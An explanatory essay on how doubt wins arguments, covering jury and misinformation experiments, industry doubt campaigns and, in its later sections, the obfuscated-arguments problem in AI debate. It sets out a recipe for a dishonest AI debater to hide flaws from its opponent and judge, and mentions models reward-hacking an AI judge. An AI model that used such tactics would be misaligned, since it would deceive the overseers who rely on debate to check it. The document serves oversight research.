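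An implausible alternative suspect can hurt the defence. Tenney and colleagues cite earlier research in which a weak defence raised confidence in the prosecution's case, apparently because people concluded that the defence had nothing better. Tenney's team saw slight hints of this reaction among students who read about three alternative suspects.

Two trial consultants responded to the article. Julie Blackman thought the strategy would work mainly in cases about who committed the crime, and could backfire for a company executive whom jurors expect to take responsibility. Stanley Brodsky agreed that jurors need something to believe in place of the prosecution's case. He had once asked potential jurors in a rural county whether a murder defendant should have to prove his innocence, whatever the law says, and over 40% said yes. One county is limited evidence, but a lawyer facing those jurors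 would be unwise to rely on the burden of proof.

### Corrections that leave a gap

Jurors who hear only rebuttals have to give up an explanation without getting another. Johnson and Seifert (1993) studied people in that position in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*. They had 81 students read short messages about a warehouse fire. For most of the students, an early message placed cans of oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet near where the fire began. Some later learned that the closet had in fact been empty. Others learned this and also that firefighters had found petrol-soaked rags, which suggested arson.

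The students then answered questions such as what might have caused the toxic fumes. The table shows how many of their answers, on average, fitted the idea that carelessly stored paint and gas had caused or worsened the fire.

| What the students read | Answers that fitted the paint and gas |
|---|---|
| Paint and gas, with no correction | 4.32 |
| Paint and gas, then a correction | 4.14 |
| Paint and gas, then a correction and the rags | 2.60 |
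| An empty closet from the start, and the rags | 2.10 |

The correction alone made almost no difference, although 95% of the students who received it remembered it. Johnson and Seifert think that people keep using a discredited cause when they have no other way to explain what happened. The messages also mentioned oily smoke, explosions and toxic fumes, which paint and gas would explain but an empty closet would not.

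That also partly excuses the students, since oily smoke and explosions are some evidence that something volatile was burning, and the police could have been wrong about the closet. The students' answers don't show exactly what they believed, either. In a companion experiment, two of the three groups read about paint and gas in the closet, but only 13% of all the students named these when asked directly what was responsible for the fire. As in the murder trial, the replacement came with new evidence, which would have made the paint and gas a less likely cause even without a correction.

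Later research supports the main result. *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation* (Kan, Pizzonia and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviews of many experiments confirm that a replacement explanation makes a correction more effective, though it rarely removes all influence of the original claim. Kan and colleagues found the same benefit in their own three experiments. Under some conditions, a correction that named the false claim and gave a replacement explanation removed the claim's influence completely.

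These results suggest that casting doubt is harder than the burden of proof implies. Someone who attacks an explanation that people already accept may need to offer another one, and can then expect questions about it. The murder trial suggests that offering an alternative is still less work than proving it. But the students in both experiments already had a good explanation when they encountered the doubts. Doubt alone may work much better on people who haven't settled on an explanation.

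### Do the opponents of a motion win more debates?

Competitive debates, in which one side proposes a motion and the other opposes it, provide a rougher comparison. The largest collection comes from debate.org, where users debated in writing and other users voted on who was more convincing. In the 6,967 debates that *GRASP* (2026) analyses, the opposing side won 59%. *Sequence Graph Network for Online Debate Analysis* (2024) selects debates from the same website differently and finds that the opposing side won 65%. It also reports that winners tended to write more and make more counterarguments, while losers spent more of their effort reinforcing their own ideas.

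This is weak evidence that the doubter has an advantage. Nobody assigned the debaters to sides at random, so better debaters may have preferred to oppose motions, or users may have proposed motions that were hard to defend. The 6,967 debates are also less than a tenth of the original 78,376, mainly because most debates attracted fewer than five votes.

The Intelligence Squared debates in the US are a better source, because panels of experts argue before an audience that votes before and after the debate. *Conversational flow in Oxford-style debates* (2016) explains that the winner is the side whose share of the vote grows more. A side therefore doesn't win just because the audience already agreed with it. In the 118 debates collected for *Winning on the Merits* (2017), the proposing side won 60, or 51%. With so few debates, the true rate could be from about 42% to 60%. The scoring also gives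 only limited credit for doubt. The opponents benefit if supporters of the motion become unsure, but they gain nothing by leaving undecided people undecided.

The wording of the motion can matter too. *Motion Statistics*, from the 2023 World Universities Debating Championship, gives the average score for each side, with 1.5 points being an even result. On the first motion, about whether leaving a player out of a World Cup final squad was in the team's interest, the opposition led by 1.74 to 1.26. On the second, about whether it is better for people to see the quality of art as subjective, the proposing side led by 1.63 to 1.37. Organisers could separate the effect of opposing from that of the topic by reversing the motion in half of the debates, so that some teams propose that art is subjective and others that it is objective.

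## Does organised doubt work in public controversies?

A company accused of selling something dangerous can go on selling it until a regulator acts or its customers leave, so keeping people unsure is enough. Unlike the side opposing a motion in a debate, it doesn't have to win a vote by the end of the evening.

The tobacco industry is the best-known example, partly because so many of its internal documents are now public. A few thousand leaked in 1994, and millions more came out through a 1998 settlement with 46 US states (Smith and McDaniel, 2016, *The Policy Dystopia Model*).

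The tobacco industry's campaign began in December 1953, after researchers had produced tumours in mice by painting them with cigarette tar. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) describes how the heads of six tobacco companies hired the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton and set up a research committee the following year. *Manufacturing Uncertainty* (Michaels and Monforton, 2005) reports that, on the firm's advice, the industry stressed that nobody had established cause and effect, that statistics didn't provide the answers and that scientists needed to do much more research. The industry could make these points without claiming that cigarettes were safe.

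In 1969, someone at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote that "Doubt is our product", because doubt was the best way to compete with the facts the public already had in mind. According to SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*, the memo was about adding text to cigarette advertisements. The writer hoped a controversy would let the industry put across its own "real facts", so doubt was partly a way to get a claim heard. SourceWatch also quotes Fred Panzer of the industry's Tobacco Institute, who in 1972 described a "holding strategy", used for nearly twenty years, of creating doubt about the health charge "without actually denying it".

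Opponents of climate policy later did much the same. In early 2003, the Republican consultant Frank Luntz advised his clients to keep the lack of scientific certainty at the centre of the debate. He expected voters to change their minds about global warming if they came to believe the science was settled, and he warned that the scientific debate was closing but "not yet closed".

### Four ways to keep a question open

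A doubter can demand more proof than anyone could supply. *The Science for Profit Model* describes how the tobacco industry wanted people to reject any study that found less than a doubling of risk. Second-hand smoke raises the risk of lung cancer by about 20% and of heart disease by about 30%, so a study that measured these risks correctly would be rejected however large it was. Small increases deserve some suspicion because other differences between people can produce them. That is a reason to do better studies, but the industry's rule would have rejected those too.

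Funding research also helps to cast doubt, even if the research is sound. The tobacco industry supported Wilhelm Hueper, who showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. His findings let the industry point to a cause other than smoking, much as the gambling stepbrother was another suspect in the mock murder trial.

Doubters can also draw attention to whatever scientists haven't explained. In the 1960s, the Tobacco Institute published a journal for doctors and scientists, and its public relations advisers wanted the headlines to emphasise "Controversy! Contradiction! Other Factors! Unknowns!" In *Manufacturing doubt*, Maani, van Schalkwyk and colleagues tested modern messages that point to other causes of harm in five randomised trials. People read messages from either industry-sponsored or independent organisations about the risks of fossil fuels, smoking, alcohol or sugary drinks.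 The industry-sponsored messages left more people unsure or wrongly certain about the risk, especially people who knew little about it.

Finally, a critic can criticise the studies one at a time. By 1980, four studies had found that children with flu or chickenpox who took aspirin were more likely to develop Reye's syndrome, a disease that killed one in three children who got it. The aspirin industry listed 17 flaws in these studies and asked for better research.

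Suppose the four studies were independent, and each one's result was three times as likely if aspirin raised the risk as it would be if aspirin didn't. Starting from even odds, one study raises the probability that aspirin raised the risk to 75%, well below a 95% standard. All four together raise it to about 99%. A critic who truthfully says that each study falls short of proof would therefore be wrong to conclude that the four together do too. Even if the critic discredits one study, the other three raise the probability to about 96%.

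Michaels and Monforton argue that US law encourages this piecemeal approach. Since 1993, federal judges have had to screen expert testimony for reliability. In 1994 the drug regulator asked the maker of Parlodel, a drug that stops milk production, to stop selling it to new mothers because of reports of strokes and heart attacks. Judges in several later lawsuits still refused to let jurors hear experts who agreed with the regulator.

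### A propagandist who tells only the truth

Weatherall and colleagues built a mathematical model to find out whether selection alone can mislead people. In the model, scientists compare an old treatment, known to work half the time, with a new one that is slightly better. The scientists know only that the new treatment is either slightly better or slightly worse. Those who favour it try it on a fixed number of patients, share their results with colleagues and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the odds calculation used earlier for standards of proof.

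Policy makers do no research. They start out sceptical of the new treatment and hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist. The propagandist sees every study but passes on only those in which the new treatment failed more often than it worked. Nobody fabricates results, and the scientists publish all of theirs.

Suppose the new treatment works 55% of the time, but the policy makers know only that the rate is either 55% or 45%. A study with *s* successes and *f* failures multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by (0.55/0.45)^(*s* − *f*). Each success therefore multiplies the odds by about 1.22, and each failure divides them by the same amount.

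Suppose 20 scientists each treat ten patients. On average, a study has one more success than failures. But about 26% of the studies, or roughly five of the 20, have more failures than successes by chance. Together, these five have about 16 more failures than successes. The table shows the average effect on a policy maker who starts out 25% sure that the new treatment is better.

| What the policy maker hears | Successes minus failures | Belief afterwards |
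|---|---|---|
| All 20 studies | +20 | 95% |
| Ten of the studies | +10 | 71% |
| All 20, plus the propagandist's selection | +4 | 43% |
| Ten, plus the propagandist's selection | −6 | 9% |

A second round of the same kind of research lowers the belief of the policy maker in the last row further, to about 3%, while the scientists become surer of the truth. With these numbers, a policy maker has to hear from at least 16 of the 20 scientists to move towards the truth on average.

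Some of the damage occurs because policy makers count a study twice, once when the scientist reports it and again when the propagandist does. If they ignore the second report, hearing from nine scientists is enough. Weatherall and colleagues also ran their simulations without double counting and found that the propagandist was less effective but the overall pattern was similar.

Larger studies help much more. If each study had 1,000 patients, fewer than one in a thousand would point the wrong way, and the propagandist would have almost nothing to pass on. A propagandist who pays for research should therefore prefer tiny studies. If the propagandist divided 1,000 patients into one-patient studies, about 450 would end in failure, and the propagandist could publish those and hide the rest.

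A journalist who tries to be fair can unintentionally slow people's progress towards the truth. In another version of the model, policy makers hear only from a journalist who reports one study on each side in every round. They still approach the truth, because favourable studies tend to support the claim slightly more strongly than unfavourable ones count against it. But in the example above, such a pair carries only about a quarter as much weight as two studies picked at random.

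The model assumes that policy makers never ask why they are seeing a particular study. If they did, the propagandist's selection could backfire. If the new treatment worked only 45% of the time, about ten of the 20 studies would have been unfavourable. A policy maker who knew that there were 20 studies, and that the propagandist passes on every unfavourable one, should be reassured to receive only five. Receiving five is about 15 times as probable if the new treatment is better as if it is worse.

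The propagandist in this model also achieves more than doubt, since policy makers can end up nearly certain of something false.

### Paying to keep citizens unsure

Sharing other people's studies is free in that model, so the propagandist has no reason to stop. *Manufacturing Doubt* (Bramoullé and Orset, 2015) instead models an industry that has to pay for its propaganda. The industry, whose pollution may or may not be harmful, can buy reports that the pollution is harmless, at a fixed price each. Citizens mistake every report for independent science, and the government then regulates according to what citizens believe.

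Each report the industry buys divides citizens' odds that the pollution is harmful by the same factor. In Bramoullé and Orset's worked example, the industry buys no reports while scientists think harm is less than 30% likely. Once the scientists' estimate rises above 30%, the industry buys just enough reports to keep the citizens' estimate at 30%. When the scientists' estimate passes 97%, the industry stops buying reports, and the citizens' estimate jumps to match the scientists'.

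The industry has to pay for more reports as scientists become surer. If each report halves the odds citizens give the claim, holding their confidence at 30% takes a little over one report when scientists are 50% confident, more than four when they are 90% confident, and more than six when they are 97% confident. The first few reports also achieve very little against a strong consensus. One report can lower citizens' confidence from 50% to 33%, but only from 97% to 94%. The industry would have to pay for several reports with little effect before any had a large one, and once scientists are sure enough, this isn't worth the money.

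The model predicts long delays followed by sudden changes in public opinion, which Bramoullé and Orset think matches what happened with tobacco and climate change. It also suggests that an independent agency may want to defend against organised doubt by funding far more research than would otherwise be worthwhile, because scientists who are nearly certain are too expensive to contradict.

But in the model, the industry can't give money to politicians, and no environmental group argues against it. Real tobacco companies also kept disputing the evidence for decades after it became overwhelming, perhaps because doubt was useful in lawsuits as well as in politics.

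### Dismissing a true report as fake

A politician caught saying something offensive can try to create doubt with a single sentence. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar’s Dividend*, tested this tactic in five experiments with 15,287 US adults. Participants saw a real scandal involving one of four former politicians, two from each party. In most of the experiments, the politician then either said nothing or falsely called the story fake. The researchers wrote two versions of the denial, one stressing that nobody can tell what is true any more and the other blaming political opponents.

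Among people who had read about the scandal, both versions raised support for the politician. Pooled across four experiments, the first version raised it by 0.17 standard deviations and the second by 0.21. In the first experiment, about 44% of those who heard no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32–34% of those who read a denial. Even supporters of the other party became somewhat more favourable.

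Video was much harder to dismiss. Of the 15,287 participants, 3,467 were in the video conditions, where the politician called the recording a deepfake. That claim had no clear effect in three of four tests. In the fourth, just after the November 2022 US elections, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations.

It isn't clear that the denials worked by creating doubt. In the last experiment, 44% of people who heard no reply believed that the politician had made the remark, and the two denials lowered this to 36% and 35%. The earlier experiments, which used less precise questions about belief, found no clear change in it, even though support rose. In a separate comparison with 2,996 people, calling the story fake did better than apologising but not clearly better than a plain "I didn't do it", so the talk about fake news may have added little to an ordinary lie.

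Video may also offer less protection than these results suggest. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people, recruited mainly in Germany, a genuine clip of one of two US politicians slurring their words. Some then read an apology, while others read a false claim that the clip was a deepfake. Those who read the false claim rated the politician's leadership a little above 4 on a seven-point scale, compared with about 3 among those who read the apology.

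Nobody in this experiment saw the clip without a reply, so the apology may have hurt the politician more than the lie helped. Participants who read the lie were more inclined to think the video was manipulated, but this doubt seems to have accounted for only about a sixth of the advantage in leadership ratings that lying had over apologising.

### How much did the doubt itself achieve?

The same problem is worse in the historical cases. Weatherall and colleagues admit that smoking was part of everyday life, including for doctors and legislators, and that the industry gave politicians a lot of money. Laws might have changed slowly even without a campaign. Their model shows that selective evidence can mislead people, but they rely on historians' work to argue that this happened.

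The industry's own verdict is weak evidence. After five and a half years, Hill and Knowlton's consultants boasted that they had created an awareness of "doubts and uncertainties", but they had an obvious interest in saying so. The Tobacco Institute planned to measure its influence by surveying opinion before and after a campaign, which its chief executives approved in 1967. But television networks apparently refused the planned advertisements, according to the UCSF Industry Documents Library's *Tobacco Industry Project List appendix* (2015).

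In the aspirin case, the doubters failed to convince the experts at the Centers for Disease Control, who warned doctors in 1980 on the strength of the four studies. But with help from the White House's budget office, the industry delayed a public education campaign by two years and compulsory labels by four. Regulators required the labels in 1986, after a consumer group went to court. The 17 flaws may have given officials a respectable reason to wait, but the industry also needed officials willing to use it.

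It also needed a favourable default, since aspirin stayed on sale without a warning until somebody acted. The default also mattered in a 1974 dispute over vinyl chloride. Hill and Knowlton told the plastics industry to say that nobody had shown a health hazard at the exposure level the industry was proposing for workers. In private, the firm reminded its client that nobody had shown that level to be safe either. If the burden of proof had been on the manufacturers, the same lack of evidence would have counted against them.

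Many of these campaigns eventually failed. By 2007, tobacco companies were defending themselves in court by saying that everyone had always known smoking was bad for you, according to the historian Robert Proctor (Medical Xpress, *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says*, 2007). But a campaign that loses the argument can still succeed commercially if it protects sales for decades. Doubt was probably most effective where powerful people already had reasons to wait, so these cases are poor evidence that a doubter without money or friends in government would do as well.

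### When is it reasonable to ask for more evidence?

Sometimes the people demanding more evidence are right. Doctors once had good evidence that certain heart drugs reduced irregular heartbeats, and many concluded that the drugs prevented deaths. When researchers later counted deaths, they found that the drugs substantially increased them. Industry money had gone to the heartbeat studies, and a sceptic who insisted on counting deaths would have saved lives.

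Industry is not alone in making unreasonable demands. Michaels and Monforton, who argue for stronger regulation, concede that environmental activists can block useful advances by insisting on certainty that a new technology will do no harm. A critic's motives also don't show that the criticism is wrong, and some of the 17 flaws in the aspirin studies may well have been real.

A better test is whether the critic will say in advance what evidence would be enough, and accept it when it arrives. Someone who asks for a particular study, with good reason to think it could change the conclusion, is doing what scientists are supposed to do. A critic who has a new objection to every study probably wants delay. Paying for the study also counts in a critic's favour, but only if the researchers are free to publish whatever they find. Michaels and Monforton want companies that submit research to regulators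 to disclose whether the researchers had that freedom.

The harm caused by waiting also matters. In 1854, the doctor John Snow traced a cholera outbreak in London to a water pump and recommended removing its handle, which cost almost nothing. If officials had insisted on certainty, they would have waited another 30 years for someone to identify the bacterium. Bramoullé and Orset report that the European Environment Agency found far fewer needless precautions than early warnings that governments wrongly ignored. That supports acting early, although needless precautions may be harder to spot, since people have little reason to check whether a danger they avoided was real.

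Critics may also rely on evidence that could not have revealed the harm. In 1973, manufacturers of the dye ingredient dichlorobenzidine opposed regulation, saying they knew of "not a single case" of cancer caused by it. At one plant, workers had switched to the chemical only in the mid-1960s, too recently for it to have caused a noticeable rise in bladder cancer. A 1995 study of the plant found eight times the expected risk of the disease.

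## What is the obfuscated-arguments problem in AI debate?

In AI debate too, an argument may be flawed even if nobody can find the flaw. The method relies on the opposing debater to find mistakes, but sometimes neither debater can. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) defines an obfuscated argument as one with a flaw that is computationally intractable for both debaters to find, meaning the search would take far more computing than they have.

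### Following one branch

The prime-counting debate was an example of recursive debate. In this format, Alice supports her answer with sub-claims, Bob disputes one, and Alice has to break that one down further until the judge can check the disputed point.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that submits a large change to a program. A second AI system claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first system traces the function step by step, and the second disputes a step that relies on a code library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge now only has to look up a version number and doesn't need to understand the rest of the code.

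This can save a lot of work. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* analyses a debate with two levels. Suppose an AI system's own reasoning takes 1,000 steps, and explaining each step to a human takes another 1,000, so the full explanation has a million steps. In a debate, Alice writes out her 1,000 steps, Bob disputes one, and Alice writes out the 1,000 steps that explain it. She writes only 2,000 steps in total. Adding more levels saves even more work.

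### Physics questions and human debaters

*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes how a team at OpenAI tried this with people in late 2019. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short but tricky problems. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble floats in water, and the reader must say whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. They set the target high because they wanted honesty to have a large and systematic advantage.

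The early debates fell short of this, even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater could ignore an awkward question, pretend not to understand it or reply with another question. So the team introduced a recursive format that forced the debaters to settle one narrow point.

Dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguity. One argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. The displacement increases only if "the iceberg" means the ice without the air, but an increase would make the water spill only if the term includes the air. The debater could use whichever meaning suited the step under attack.

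The team's answer was cross-examination, in which Bob may question a copy of Alice as she was when she made the statement, before she knew which step he would attack. If the copy commits to one meaning, Bob attacks the step that fails under it. If several copies give different meanings, he shows the judge the inconsistency. This is practical with AI systems but not with people, so the team devised substitutes, such as questioning a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate.

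A third tactic was to make true statements that together suggested something false. The honest debater couldn't refute any of them, so the team let debaters dispute which answer the statements supported.

The team also noticed that the debater making a case had an advantage. Debates seemed to go worse when the honest debater could only attack a dishonest debater's compelling case than when the honest debater had a case to make. The new rules therefore required both sides to make a case and let each attack the other's.

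Cross-examination also expands the range of problems that debate can settle in theory. Irving and colleagues had shown that debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that can be solved with a reasonable amount of memory. Cross-examination extends this to NEXP, which includes problems whose only known proofs are exponentially long, provided each step is easy to check. The length of such a proof can double with every symbol added to the question, so the proof for a 300-symbol question could have more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe.

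Both results assume the debaters have unlimited computing power. The researchers didn't expect real debaters to have it, but they hoped AI systems would know enough shortcuts to navigate an enormous argument without reading it all.

### The tactic they could not stop

Beth Barnes played both sides of one debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that without friction the water had to squirt equally far from both, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could use Bernoulli's principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure, to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and its water would go farther. Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong, but she couldn't find the flaw.

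Under the rules at the time, judges had to accept an argument if the opponent couldn't show a flaw in it. They could instead have compared the two arguments as a whole and preferred the simpler one about perpetual motion. But debate is supposed to spare judges from weighing whole arguments, which would be much harder on a subject they didn't understand.

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that, as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying. Geoffrey Irving and others had warned years earlier that some flaws would be too hard to find. The new finding was that people could often produce such flaws in ordinary language, in arguments that looked much like honest ones.

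### The factors of RSA-2048

Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes, to illustrate the problem. The debate is about whether the number has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater uses a primality test, which can show that the number isn't prime without finding its factors, and proves that the test is reliable.

The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. If both claims were true, RSA-2048 would be prime. The honest debater knows that at least one is false, but not which. Someone who always knew which claim to dispute could find the smaller factor by halving the range about 1,000 times, so knowing where to object is as hard as factoring the number.

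The dishonest debater can also divide the range into thousands of intervals and claim that each contains no factor. At most two of these claims are false, and the honest debater can only check them one at a time.

Alice, the dishonest debater, doesn't know where the factors are either, and the trick depends on this. She has to build an argument whose flaw she can't find herself. If she knew where it was false, Bob would know too, because they are copies of the same AI system and know the same things.

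### A recipe for an obfuscated argument

Barnes and Christiano also give a general method. Alice wants to defend a false claim, F. She picks a statement A that neither debater can settle and that has a 50% chance of being true. She then claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

In formal logic, "if A, then F" is false only when A is true and F is false. Since F is false, exactly one of Alice's two claims is false. It is the second claim if A is true and the first otherwise. Neither debater can tell which, so each claim has a 50% chance of being false.

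If Bob disputes the first claim, Alice picks another uncertain statement, B, and divides her support for A in the same way. She claims that B implies A, and that if B implies A, then A is true. Both claims hold when A is true, but exactly one fails when A is false, and B determines which. She can split the second claim similarly, using a third statement. She then has four claims, of which exactly one is false, and each has a 25% chance of being the false one. Every further level doubles the number of claims, so after ten levels there are 1,024, each with less than a 0.1% chance of being false.

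In an ordinary debate, Alice looks for a sub-claim that would probably be true if her answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if her answer is wrong. The sub-claim should also sound like something an honest debater would say and help her case if the judge accepts it. After many rounds, she either ends up defending something true or has collected enough false but plausible assumptions to argue easily for a false conclusion.

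### How many steps would the judge have to check?

If one of *N* claims is false and the judge checks *k* of them at random, the chance of finding the false one is *k*/*N*. A judge who checks ten of the 1,024 claims finds it about 1% of the time, and would need to check 512 to have a 50% chance.

The prime-counting debate described earlier breaks down in a similar way if Bob can only estimate. Barnes and colleagues consider two debaters who know the total for a large range and can count small ranges exactly, but can only estimate the totals for ranges in between. Suppose Alice overstates the number of primes below a billion by 64. She adds half of the excess to her estimate for each half of the range, and Bob has to choose a half at random. After 20 splits, they reach a range of about 1,000 numbers, which Bob can count. There are only about 64 errors among about a million such ranges, so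 if the estimates are good enough, he catches her roughly once in 16,000 debates.

Random checks work much better when a conclusion can be false only if many of its steps are false. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* gives the example of a claim that counts as true if most published papers support it. Suppose Alice says two thirds of them do, when fewer than half do. Then at least a quarter of the papers she cites don't support the claim, and eight random checks would expose her about 90% of the time. If she instead says 50 out of 99 papers support it, a single false citation can change the result, and Bob may have to check all 50.

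Barnes and Christiano conclude that judges can trust an argument only if a random search would probably find its flaws. Such an argument must either be short or stay correct unless it has many flaws. They believe that many important decisions have no supporting argument of either kind.

### The same trick for a doubter

So far the dishonest debater has been the one making the claim. But suppose Alice's conclusion is true and her argument is long and sound. Bob can say that one of her thousand steps must be wrong but that he can't tell which, just as an honest opponent of an obfuscated argument would.

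| | The conclusion is false | The conclusion is true |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant says | A flaw is very unlikely | A flaw is very unlikely |
| The doubter says | There is a flaw, but I can't find it | There is a flaw, but I can't find it |
| The honest debater is | The doubter | The claimant |
| A step picked at random is | Almost always correct | Always correct |

Only the last row could help the judge, and it helps very little. Suppose a judge thinks a 1,024-step argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain exactly one false step. After checking ten steps and finding them all correct, the judge should be about 50.2% confident that the argument is sound. To reach 95%, the judge would have to check about 970 steps and find no errors.

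The kind of dishonesty that succeeds depends on the judge's default rule. If the judge accepts an argument until someone finds the flaw, false arguments win, but if the judge rejects an argument because nobody can rule out a flaw, any long argument loses, even a sound one. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* describes obfuscated arguments as a way for a dishonest debater to force a draw, and a draw is enough for someone who only wants to cast doubt.

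The debaters could state how probable each step is, but then the judge has to distinguish between very similar numbers. Barnes and Christiano laid out an honest physics argument that had around 30 sub-claims when less than half of it was written. The largest disagreement about any final step was between almost 100% and 96%. If 30 independent steps each have a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that they all are is 97%. If each has a 96% chance, it is 29%. A layperson who can't tell 96% from 99.9% therefore can't tell whether the conclusion is nearly certain or probably unsupported.

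An honest claimant has one other defence, which is to persuade the judge that the doubter would have found a flaw if there were one. The doubter's failure to find one would then be good evidence for the argument. But the doubter might have missed a flaw, or the claimant may not know whether the doubter would have found it. Even a claimant who does know may know only from long experience with similar problems, which is hard to convey to a judge who has none.

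### What debaters with limited computing can establish

Obfuscation removes the advantage of recursion. In the two-level debate, Alice wrote 2,000 steps instead of a million because Bob knew which of the first 1,000 to dispute. If he doesn't know, he may have to examine the explanations of all 1,000, which brings the total back to a million.

Barnes and Christiano put this in terms of complexity theory. If the debaters are limited to realistic computing power, judges can trust only conclusions in a class called MA, after Merlin and Arthur. Merlin, who is powerful but whom Arthur doesn't trust, gives Arthur a complete written proof. Arthur checks it in a reasonable amount of time and may make random choices as he does. The proof therefore has to be short enough to write out, unlike the enormous proofs that NEXP allows.

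A commenter on their post suggested that both debaters write out their whole argument at the start, in language the judge understands, and then quote from each other's arguments. The reply accepted that this works and said people would probably run debates much like this in practice. But this method covers only arguments short enough for the debaters to write out. And if a developer can check every step with a model trained to imitate a human checker, they have little need for an elaborate debate.

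*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proves a related limit, treating human judgement as a black box that returns only a verdict on each question. Suppose the best available argument has *N* separate final steps, all of which must be true, and the judge can check *m* of them. For some false version of the argument, the judge's chance of accepting it differs by at most *m*/*N* from the chance of accepting the true version, which is no better than checking steps at random. This holds even if the judge can see the layout of the whole argument and has an honest Bob to help. Better rules can't remove this limit unless they use more information about the judgements or the debaters find a sturdier argument.

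These limits would matter less if an expert's reasons were always easy to write down. Barnes and Christiano think experts are often justified in being 90% confident in a claim even when they couldn't produce an argument that makes a layperson equally confident in a reasonable time. For example, a doctor who has seen thousands of cases may recognise a disease at a glance but have no short proof that the recognition is reliable. An AI system that has learned from far more examples could have the same difficulty on a larger scale.

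### Do honest arguments look different?

The honest and dishonest arguments in the RSA-2048 debate differ. One commenter asked why the judge couldn't check every step of the honest debater's proof, which is a good objection because proofs about primality tests are manageable while the search for factors isn't. Barnes and Christiano concede that the honest debater might be able to explain this difference to the judge, and they don't expect this example to defeat debate. They think the physics arguments are harder to tell apart. Long-accepted false proofs, such as Kempe's, also show that a flawed argument needn't look suspicious.

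A judge who distrusts long arguments in which every step must hold will also distrust many honest arguments, because they have the same structure. Distrusting an argument that differs from how the debater reached the answer has a similar problem, since honest debaters often reach an answer by intuition and then have to construct a different argument for someone who doesn't share that intuition.

Another commenter suggested that the honest debater start a second debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. The reply called this the obvious next step, but warned that the honest debater's reasons might be only a feeling that this way of approaching a physics problem makes things messy. The commenter also asked whether anyone had shown the arguments to other experts to see if they could find the flaws. Nobody had done this systematically.

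The evidence is fairly thin. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in the human debates, and the Bernoulli case supports this. But the researchers were also looking for ways to break debate, and Barnes and Christiano don't report how often these arguments fooled judges. They also say that the tactic is less clearly useful in free-form debates, where a dishonest debater has many other tactics available.

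Obfuscated arguments may also be harder to build outside mathematics and physics. A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* pointed out that the liar has to spread the chance of error over many claims, and suspected that such a lie would often soon contradict itself. Spreading the error is easy with intervals that might contain a prime factor, but a few hundred invented sub-claims about history or medicine might be much harder to keep consistent.

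The reply was that weaker versions are probably common. When someone asks for the best product or the best plan, Alice can offer the best one she has found, knowing that a longer search might find something better. Bob can usually expose this if he gets more time or computing power than she had, although a modest increase wouldn't help him with RSA-2048.

### Tests with AI debaters

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained AI debaters under a later set of rules designed to prevent obfuscation. One model divided an answer about a long passage into sub-claims, and another estimated the probability that each was true. The models exploited weaknesses in the estimates or settled into uninformative behaviour instead of learning to argue truthfully.

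Guan and Hou argue that scale alone doesn't explain the failure. But both debaters started as Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model that sometimes failed to give a valid probability before training. The result shows that incentives that are good in theory don't guarantee successful training, but it is weak evidence about current frontier models.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post from Google DeepMind, is more encouraging. When researchers trained a single model on an AI judge's verdicts about mathematics problems, its scores from the judge kept rising, but its accuracy rose and then fell. With debate training, accuracy rose along with the judge's scores. This suggests that an opponent can stop a model from learning to fool the judge, at least on these problems. However, the researchers didn't ask the debaters to build arguments whose flaws their opponents couldn't find.

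Researchers could test that by having one strong model follow Barnes and Christiano's recipe on questions with known answers, while a copy looks for the false step. They could then give the copy twice as much computing power, then ten times as much. If the copy soon began to find the flaws, developers could deal with many obfuscated arguments by giving the critic more computing power than the claimant. If it still did no better than chance, the extra computing power would be of little use.

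## Can the rules of an AI debate remove the advantage?

In the debates that Barnes and colleagues ran in 2019, the judge accepted an argument unless the opponent could show a flaw in it, so the claimant won the undecided cases. Researchers have since proposed several sets of rules to stop dishonest claimants from winning this way. The ones that come closest also put some honest claimants at a disadvantage.

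### Charging for each step

If a coin toss decides which debater picks the next sub-claim in a recursive debate, a dishonest debater can return to the same question whenever they win the toss, and the debate may never reach a point that the judge can check. Barnes and Christiano therefore introduced recursion payments. After each round, both debaters say whether they would give up a small part of their score to continue. If only one would, that debater gives up the points and picks the next sub-claim. If both would, one is chosen at random to do so, and if neither would, the debate ends.

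Recursion payments penalize stalling, but Barnes and Christiano say that their rules don't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. The payments may even discourage an honest doubter. Suppose winning earns 100 points, Bob loses one point each time he chooses which claim to examine next, and Alice has hidden a single error among 1,024 claims, ten levels down. Bob would lose ten points for a 0.1% chance of reaching the error, an expected gain of about a tenth of a point.

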